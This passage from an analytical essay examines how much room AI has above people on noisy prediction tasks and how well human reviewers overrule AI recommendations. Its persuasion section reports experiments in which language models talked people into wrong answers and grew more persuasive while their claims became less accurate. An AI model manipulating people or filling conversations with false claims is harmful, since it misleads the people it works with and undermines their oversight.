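Good teams have probably removed much of their noise already, so they likely have the most left to gain from gathering more information. AI also has its clearest advantage there. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read official election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. The documents were public, but few people with three days per question would have read them,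 even though the Pros could have. Human forecasters may be close to the best accuracy possible with what a person can read in three days, but an AI can read more than that, and people may be well below the best accuracy possible with everything on the public internet.

De Neufville doesn't think AI is near its own ceiling either. Bots still fail to load some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning. At least the page-loading problem should be easy to fix.

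### Longer horizons and "what if" questions

Forecasts get worse as the event gets further away. In the ForecastBench data, ten extra days of news cut the market's Brier score by about 9%. Skill can offset some of the accuracy lost to distance. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

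Even the best forecast is poor on long-range questions, which leaves less for foresight to gain, but people can still fall well short of the limit by getting the base rate wrong. Take a type of event that happens in 20% of cases. If nobody can tell the cases apart, the best forecast is 20% every time, and the floor on the expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If a brilliant forecaster could split the cases into two halves, one with a 35% chance and the other with a 5% chance, the floor would fall to 0.1375, an improvement of 0.0225. But a person who gives every case 35%, perhaps because the events are vivid and frightening, scores 0.1825, which is 0.0225 worse than forecasting 20% every time.

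Studies of very long forecasts are rare because researchers must wait decades for the outcomes. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The generalists were therefore clearly below the limit on nuclear weapons. The border result is consistent with a low limit on predictability, although the specialists may have lacked a good theory. Predictability fell at different rates for different topics, so a long horizon alone doesn't put people near the limit.

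Planning also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI in about late 2025, it did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting, but expected it to improve gradually. AI's lag is mildly good news for overseers, because choosing a strategy means comparing what would happen under different actions.

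Two forecasters can have nearly equal Brier scores and still disagree widely about rare events, including the risks an overseer most needs to get right. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centers. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. If 2.2% was exactly right, the 1% forecast's expected Brier score would be only 0.00014 worse, a difference too small for any tournament to detect. On a question about a catastrophe, the same error would understate the expected damage by more than half.

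## Which other noisy tasks leave little room above people?

Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is the best-documented noisy task, apart from forecasting world events, on which ordinary people come close to machines. But the gap widens under conditions more like those in a real court. Machines also do poorly at predicting how a child's life will turn out or how far a post will spread online. Researchers have rarely tested people on the same cases, so we mostly don't know how much room those tasks leave above people. Other noisy tasks, including weather forecasting and guessing the next word of a text, proved to have a lot of room above people.

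### The lives of 4,242 families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, which interviewers had gathered between the child's birth and age 9. They could also train their models on the outcomes for half of the families, while the organizers kept the other outcomes for scoring.

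The organizers used a score called R², which compares a model's squared error with that of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of guessing the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1 and a useless one has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. If grades and predictions both follow bell curves, a model with an R² of 0.2 would correctly pick which of two children has the better grades about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

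A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winning entries and better than many others. Three of the variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the same outcome or something close to it. The teams used quite different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and they mostly failed on the same families.

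These six outcomes weren't unusually hard. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A model with a single variable typically scored only 0.01 lower than the complex one. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and height (0.62), though for height a model using only the child's sex and height at age 9 did as well as the complex one.

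In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor report that they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting child maltreatment or insurance risk, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this mainly to safety. Another possible reason is that newer methods have had little accuracy to add.

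### Why the predictions failed

A low R² doesn't show that the ceiling is low. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They chose many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted.

Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. During the term covered by the reported grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. The data available for the prediction stopped at age 9 and could not have shown these events, so the error was irreducible for this task.

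Other errors came from gaps in the questionnaire. Lola did much better than predicted, with help from an elderly neighbor who looked after her before school and grandparents whose address got her into a better school. The survey could have included questions about people like that. Hennessey did much worse than predicted. On the survey, she chose the lowest available answer, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. These errors were irreducible given the study's inputs, though better questions might have removed some of them. The interviews didn't reveal a short list of missing questions that would have improved predictions for most children.

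Lundberg and colleagues separate all of this from learning error, which is the distance between a model's predictions and the best ones possible from the same inputs. Learning error is probably large here too. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables down to 1,000, a model that let any two of them interact would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 families. Adding variables lowers the irreducible error but can increase learning error. The winning R² of 0.19 for grades is therefore roughly a lower bound on the ceiling, which might be far higher.

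The contest is even weaker evidence about how much room there is above people, because it had no human forecasters. The four-variable model is the closest substitute because an expert chose its variables, but a computer set their weights. A teacher or an aunt who knew the child might have predicted better than any of the 160 teams by using information that wasn't in the files.

### A ceiling for births

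Births are a rare case where researchers have estimated a ceiling for a life outcome, because medicine has measured some of the chance involved. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, ran a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of predicted parents who did have a child) with recall R (the share of actual new parents whom the model found):

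F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best model using survey answers had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. To find out how much better a model could do, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which chance was the only source of error:

1. They copied the age, partnership status and plans for children of real women in the survey.
2. In the simulation, every woman with a partner and a wish for a child tried to conceive each month. Chance decided when she succeeded and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, at rates that depended on her age.
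3. They added some births from failed contraception, also at random.
4. They trained a model on part of this population and scored it on the rest.

The simulated ceiling was 0.94 if failed contraception caused 1% of births and 0.86 if it caused 17%. People's stated plans are the nearest thing to a human forecast. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, and 38% of the entries beat it. The winner closed between 40% and 55% of the gap between that score and the ceiling. That range is rough, partly because the test group contained only 395 people.

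Some of the remaining gap may also be chance that the simulation left out. Simulated couples never break up, lose a job or change their minds, so Sivak and colleagues think the real ceiling is probably lower. It could also be higher, because genetic or health data might predict some of the differences in fertility that they treated as random.

Asking people whether they wanted a baby improved predictions more than adding far more data did. A second round of the contest used official records on the whole Dutch population, which covered income, jobs, homes and family networks but not people's hopes for children. The best F1 score there was 0.59, and a language model trained on life histories written out as text scored 0.57. Births were less common in this group, which lowers F1, but the records-based model also did worse than the survey-based one when both predicted for the same people. The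 records-based model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared one widely used program, COMPAS, with people recruited online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 real defendants, including details such as age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Individual participants averaged 62%. COMPAS has 137 inputs, but a simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well.

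Accuracy on this task seems to have a low ceiling, with people close to it, though the experiment made the task unusually easy to learn because participants found out after every answer whether they had been right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied the conditions. With the original setup they got similar results, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical model. Without feedback, people's accuracy fell only to 62%.

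The researchers then asked about arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. Only 11% of defendants had one, so always predicting "no" is right 89% of the time. COMPAS and the statistical model both reached 89%. People reached 83% with feedback and only 60% without it. They kept predicting too many arrests, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these arrests were. The same base-rate mistake makes long-range forecasters less accurate, and correcting it takes no special insight.

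Participants were also less accurate than a statistical model at ranking people by risk. In one group of 1,954 people on probation, 9% returned to prison or jail. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten additional facts about each person, on subjects such as work, drinking and friends. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 80% for the model's riskiest half and 50% for a random half. The additional facts made little difference to how well participants did, but they improved the model's predictions.

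Real judges have even more to read, and they seldom learn what happened to the people they released. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges release defendants with a 75% risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Better ranking can matter a lot even if accuracy barely changes. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine learning model could cut jailing before trial by 40% without increasing crime.

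So people do well at this task when someone has already picked out the few facts that matter and corrects their answers as they go. No one has measured the ceiling, even for the short descriptions. The ceiling also depends partly on the police, because the data record arrests, not crimes. Two people who commit the same offense can get different labels if only one is arrested.

### How far a post will spread

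Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how many times other users would share a link after someone posted it on Twitter. They had 852 million posts and used only information available before each one went out. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts with the most complete data. Models that used only the content of the post stayed below 0.05. The average number of shares the poster had received in the past predicted almost as well alone as all the information combined.

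They then estimated a ceiling by simulating a network of 7 million users. A post spread from user to user like an infection, and the researchers ran the same post from the same starting user 1,000 times, so any differences between runs had to be luck. If all posts were equally catchy, someone who knew everything about the starting conditions could reach an R² of 0.93. If catchiness varied by only 15% between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60. Catchier posts occasionally spread very widely, and the size of those rare successes is hard to predict.

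The simulation could produce a wide range of ceilings depending on how much the posts varied, and real networks are more complicated. The closeness of the real score, 0.48, to a ceiling of 0.60 is therefore weak evidence that little room is left. Martin and colleagues conclude only that realistic limits are probably not very different from what they achieved.

The Twitter research didn't test people. *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people predicted a post's popularity barely better than random guessing. If that holds on Twitter, unaided people predict much less accurately than the model. However, anyone who looked up the poster's past average would get most of the model's accuracy. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about people with simple tools better than it fits any claim about unaided judgment.

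### Objective ignorance and simple formulas

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "objective ignorance" to mean everything a person making a prediction doesn't know, whether the information is unknowable or just missing. Charles's move to the basement and Lola's helpful neighbor would both count. Objective ignorance is close to irreducible error for someone with a given set of inputs. Kahneman and his coauthors argue that people badly underestimate it, and so expect far more accuracy from experts than experts can deliver.

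Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula almost always did as well as the expert or better, though the margin was usually modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in predictions about health and behavior, and substantially better in only 33% to 47% of studies.

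Kahneman and Sibony explained the advantage in an interview with Contagious, a marketing magazine. A simple formula is crude, but it gives the same answer every time, whereas people are inconsistent. A short calculation shows why this costs experts less when the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose an expert follows the best formula except for random variation from case to case. Then

expert's correlation with the outcome = formula's correlation with the outcome × expert's correlation with the formula.

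Say the expert's judgments correlate at 0.8 with the formula. In a predictable task, where the formula correlates at 0.9 with the outcome, the expert manages 0.72. In a noisy task, where the formula manages 0.45, the expert gets 0.36. With bell-shaped scores, these correlations translate into how often each correctly says which of two cases will turn out higher:

| Task | Formula | Expert | Gap |
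|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| Noisy | 65% | 62% | 3 points |

The expert is equally inconsistent in both tasks, but this inconsistency reduces accuracy less in the noisy one because there is less accuracy to lose. This is the best general reason to expect small gaps in noisy domains. It applies only if the expert is using the right formula, and the people who overestimated violent crime were not.

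Some evidence from medicine favors the experts. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that simple diagnostic rules rarely outperformed doctors' judgment. A rule that missed fewer cases generally raised more false alarms. One likely reason is that a doctor can see and question the patient, while a rule uses only a few recorded signs.

In the same interview, Kahneman and Sibony said that AI algorithms bring a much larger gain than simple rules do. This was not true in the contests about life outcomes, where complex models barely improved on simple ones, but it is true of several other noisy tasks.

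### Guessing the next word

No one can reliably guess the next word in an article, because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways. Language models learn by making this guess billions of times. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022), people guessed the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in text from the internet. They were right about 29% of the time, compared with about 49% for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even much smaller models did better than people.

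Next-word prediction is very noisy, yet people were still at least 20 points below the ceiling. They understand the text well but lack a precise sense of how often each possible word follows a given phrase, which nobody needs in order to read or talk. People can perform far below the limit on a task simply because they have never had a reason to practice it.

### The moving limit on weather forecasts

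Weather is the standard example of chaos, but estimates of how far ahead anyone can forecast it have changed. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in the smallest movements of air grow and spread to larger ones so quickly that better measurements can't extend a forecast past a fixed limit. Meteorologists have usually put that limit at about two weeks.

*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) tested the traditional limit on weather forecasting with two of the most detailed weather models in the world. At the time, useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead. Making the error in the starting measurements ten times smaller extended this by up to five days, so the traditional limit seemed to hold.

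*Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged that limit. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts fitted what later happened. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. When the researchers put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, errors fell by at most 21%. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

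Tobias Selz and George Craig gave another reason for doubt in 2023, when they found that an AI weather model of this type failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, the process behind Lorenz's limit. A model that leaves out this process could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is now less certain, but these results don't establish a new one.

Hurricane forecasting is a noisy task, but AI still had considerable room to improve on skilled people with powerful tools. Whatever the ultimate limit on accuracy is, their forecasts a few days ahead were not near it. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, whose staff combine many computer models with their own judgment. Over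 the season up to 6 September, the AI model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

### Diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports an even larger gap in diagnosis. Its system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

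These cases probably had a low irreducible error, even though diagnosis can be extremely uncertain for the doctor. A medical journal publishes a difficult case only after someone has worked out the answer, so the information needed to solve it usually exists. Much of the difficulty is knowing about rare diseases and choosing the right tests, which we would expect generalists to struggle with. Specialists might have done better. The emergency cases are better evidence of room above doctors in everyday medicine, though the patients were still simulated.

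Success on past cases doesn't always carry over to a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do this when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly copying the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

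### Persuasion

Persuasion is the other task on which Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people. No one has estimated the ceiling on persuasive performance, so the evidence comes from direct comparisons between AI and people.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into a right or wrong answer by chat. The persuader was either another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for about 68% of the time with the AI and 60% with a human. The AI was also better at talking people into wrong answers.

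Experiments suggest that increasing model size alone brings diminishing gains in political persuasion. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than ones a tenth of their size. Once a model could write a coherent message that stayed on topic, extra size made no clear difference.

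That could be a ceiling for short messages, but it wasn't one for persuasion in general. A later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 models about politics. It found further gains from sources other than model size. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective methods had the model fill the conversation with facts and supposed facts, and its claims became less accurate as it became more persuasive.

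The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. The political experiments don't test it, because people give up nothing by changing their opinion about tax policy. The quiz comes closer, since people who believed a false argument lost money, but the sums were small and they thought they were choosing the answer that would pay. Being fooled about a trivia question is quite different from handing over a password or breaking a safety rule you understand. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or con artists. The results count against the idea that typical people are near the limit of persuasion, but they leave the narrower prediction open.

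### What separates the two groups

| Task and measure | Ceiling | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades at 15 (R²) | unknown | untested | 0.19 |
| Having a child within three years (F1) | 0.86 to 0.94, simulated | 0.64, from their own plans | 0.76 |
| New arrest within two years (accuracy) | unknown | 62% to 64% alone, 67% pooled | 65% to 68% |
| Shares of a Twitter post (R²) | 0.60 to 0.93, simulated | untested | 0.48 |
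| Next word or piece of a word (accuracy) | at least 49% | 29% | 49% |
| Very hard diagnoses (accuracy) | at least 83% | 36% | 83% |

The amount of noise doesn't explain these differences. GPT-3 got about half of its next-word predictions wrong, a higher error rate than COMPAS had in predicting new arrests, but GPT-3's lead over people was much larger.

A better explanation is the number of clues a predictor has to combine. One or two obvious facts, which people can also use or look up, provide nearly all the accuracy machines have achieved in predicting a new arrest or the spread of a post. Predicting tomorrow's weather depends on millions of measurements, and predicting the next word depends on countless small regularities of language. Each of these clues adds little, and people can't combine so many. Where a short formula does almost as well as the best model, the model has little advantage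 over people who use the formula. This describes only the models and data available so far.

The room above people also depends on whether the answer already exists. A patient already has the disease, and another test may reveal it. The next word of an article is already on the page. But when Charles was nine, nobody had decided where he would do his schoolwork six years later. A gap that long leaves time for accidents that no skill can foresee. Weather falls in between, because today's atmosphere largely determines the weather for the next few days but not the next few months.

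The amount of training data matters less than one might expect. The family study had only a few thousand cases, while language and weather models learned from enormous archives. But predictions from Dutch records of almost six million people were still worse than those from a small survey that asked about plans. The records lacked information about what people wanted. An AI that could read years of someone's private messages would have much of that information, so its task would have a lower irreducible error than the contestants' task did. A social worker with an hour for each family could not read the same messages.

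## Do people correct an AI well when outcomes are noisy?

People who overrule an AI on a noisy task often make its results slightly worse. A small gap in ability between the reviewer and the AI limits the damage, but it also makes the reviewer's disagreement weak evidence that the AI is wrong. Reviewers do better when they have relevant information that the AI lacks, or when the AI has malfunctioned.

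### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose an AI and a person both decide whether to approve the same loans. The AI is right 70% of the time and the person 68%, and they disagree on 20% of cases. When two parties disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so the AI's lead of 2 points must come entirely from the disagreements. Out of every 100 loans, the AI is right in 11 of the 20 disagreements and the person in 9, which makes the AI right 55% of the time when they disagree. In general,

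AI's share of disagreements = 1/2 + (AI accuracy − human accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate).

On a task where an AI can be much more accurate than people, the AI might be right 99% of the time and the person 70%, with the two disagreeing on 30% of cases. The formula then implies that the AI is right in 98% of those disagreements.

| | Little room above people | Much room above people |
|---|---|---|
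| AI's accuracy | 70% | 99% |
| Person's accuracy | 68% | 70% |
| AI is right when they disagree | 55% | 98% |
| Accuracy if the person always prevails | 68% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the person overrules only the AI's mistakes | 79% | 99.5% |

Overruling the AI adds few errors when the person and the AI are almost equally accurate. A loan officer who insisted on their own answer every time would cause 20 extra errors per 1,000 loans. On the task where the AI has much room to outperform people, doing the same would cause 290 extra errors per 1,000 cases.

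The loan officer can gain the 9 points in the bottom row only by knowing which disagreements they are right about. If 70% is the ceiling for the records they and the AI both read, the AI already gives the likelier answer in every case, and overruling it can only lower accuracy on average. If the AI is below the ceiling, the officer may spot some of its mistakes, but must be right in more than half of the cases they overrule to raise accuracy. Knowing something about the applicant that isn't in the records makes this much easier. Suppose the officer has such knowledge in 5 of the 20 disagreements and is right in 4 of those 5. Overruling the AI only in those 5 cases raises accuracy from 70% to 73%.

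### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail decisions provide some of the best field evidence. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

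A fair comparison is difficult because a strict judge sees less misconduct without predicting any better, and because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. To adjust for strictness, the researchers compared each judge with a hypothetical court that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so their cases show how such defendants behave when free. The researchers extrapolated from differences among judges to estimate what would happen if all those defendants went free.

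At equal release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, for similar kinds of defendants. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked, such as notes on a defendant's mental health. To check this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The successful judges outperformed the model's predictions of their decisions, so something outside those inputs was helping them. The less successful judges did worse than the model's predictions, which suggests that the extra information mostly added noise. The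 less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge made better bail decisions than either a risk-based recommendation system or a large language model would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge was shown the system's recommendation, either cash bail or release without a deposit, in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it, but the judge's error rate didn't change.

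The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and often called for cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble. The Wisconsin comparison counts that as an error, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness before making their comparisons. A formula can rank defendants well and still do worse than a judge because its designers set the threshold too low. A court could fix that by moving the threshold, without reviewing each case. The review *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

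### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Interviewers often believe they notice things about an applicant that a test misses. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that used an online test to help them hire for routine service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay longer.

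The hiring test only weakly predicted how long workers would stay. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions still got worse results, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation increase in exceptions. The researchers found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

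High-exception managers might have had weaker greens to choose from. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than that red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than that yellow, a difference that could easily be chance. The data didn't include job offers, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicant may have turned the job down.

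The managers had interviews and résumés as well as the test, so extra information isn't enough by itself. People also have to weigh it correctly, which is difficult when each clue is only weakly related to the outcome.

### When the tool itself is wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether people notice a broken tool. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For some time after the tool launched in 2016, the fault fed wrong inputs into the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with what they did.

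The workers corrected many of the underestimates. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. These choices were also good by a second measure, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were not as good at catching overestimates. The highest scores triggered a flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged case. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

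Unlike most of the judges and managers, the hotline workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, including the correct values of the inputs that the fault had garbled. The task was just as noisy as before, but the broken score was well below the ceiling, and the workers had the information they needed to improve on it.

### Results from human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared a person, an AI and the two together on the same task. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems.

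The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where the person was better, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment used the same design for several tasks and shows the contrast well:

| Task | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

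Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, and they would have gained 4 points by always accepting the AI's answer.

Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze new studies, all on generative AI. By October 2026 the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind the latest models. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which is different from having a person check every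 answer.

Neither analysis groups tasks by irreducible error, so both are only indirect evidence about noisy work. They do show that when the AI is stronger, letting a person decide the final answer is a poor way to combine human and AI judgment.

### Noise is a bad teacher

Noise makes it harder for reviewers to learn from their mistakes and get better at overruling an AI. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts with excellent intuition, such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that to develop real skill, people need reliable clues in their surroundings and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns can recognize a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, because sick babies show early signs and the nurses soon learn whether they were right. Stock traders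 get plenty of practice but lack reliable clues.

The loan officer in the earlier example gets poor feedback even after seeing every outcome. Overruling the AI in a typical disagreement is right 45% of the time. After 20 such decisions, the officer has a 41% chance of having been right in at least half, in which case they could reasonably conclude that overruling works. On the task where an AI can do much better than people, all 20 would probably turn out wrong, and a person would easily see that overruling doesn't work.

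Real feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

People need feedback to know whether their judgments are accurate, because they can feel confident either way. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's records showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as certain about each new candidate.

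People can still learn some uncertain tasks. Poker players lose many hands they played correctly, but they can improve because the odds are stable and they play thousands of hands. So high irreducible error doesn't rule out skilled reviewers, though it makes them slower to train and harder to recognize.

### Why people reject algorithms on uncertain tasks

People also seem to want to overrule algorithms more when outcomes are noisy. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, who were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was inherently uncertain. The paper's explanation is that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes the result as a willingness to risk very bad forecasts for a better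 chance at very good ones.

Suppose a person's annoyance grows with the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 10 causes an annoyance of 3.2 each time. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 30 the other half causes an average annoyance of 2.7. The person therefore prefers the human, even though the human's average error of 15 is 50% larger than the algorithm's. On a predictable task, the algorithm would be almost exactly right every time, so the person would have no reason to take a chance on the human.

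De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have seen people trust machines too much mostly in cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, and too little mostly when the machine predicts what people will do. On a noisy task, an overseer should therefore worry at least as much about reviewers who intervene too often as about those who approve everything.

### Testing whether a reviewer adds information

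Comparing accuracy doesn't show whether a reviewer is useful, because a person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a more direct test:

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm because all of its inputs match.
2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then count the expert's errors again.
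3. Repeat this many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions nearly always do better, the expert is using other information.

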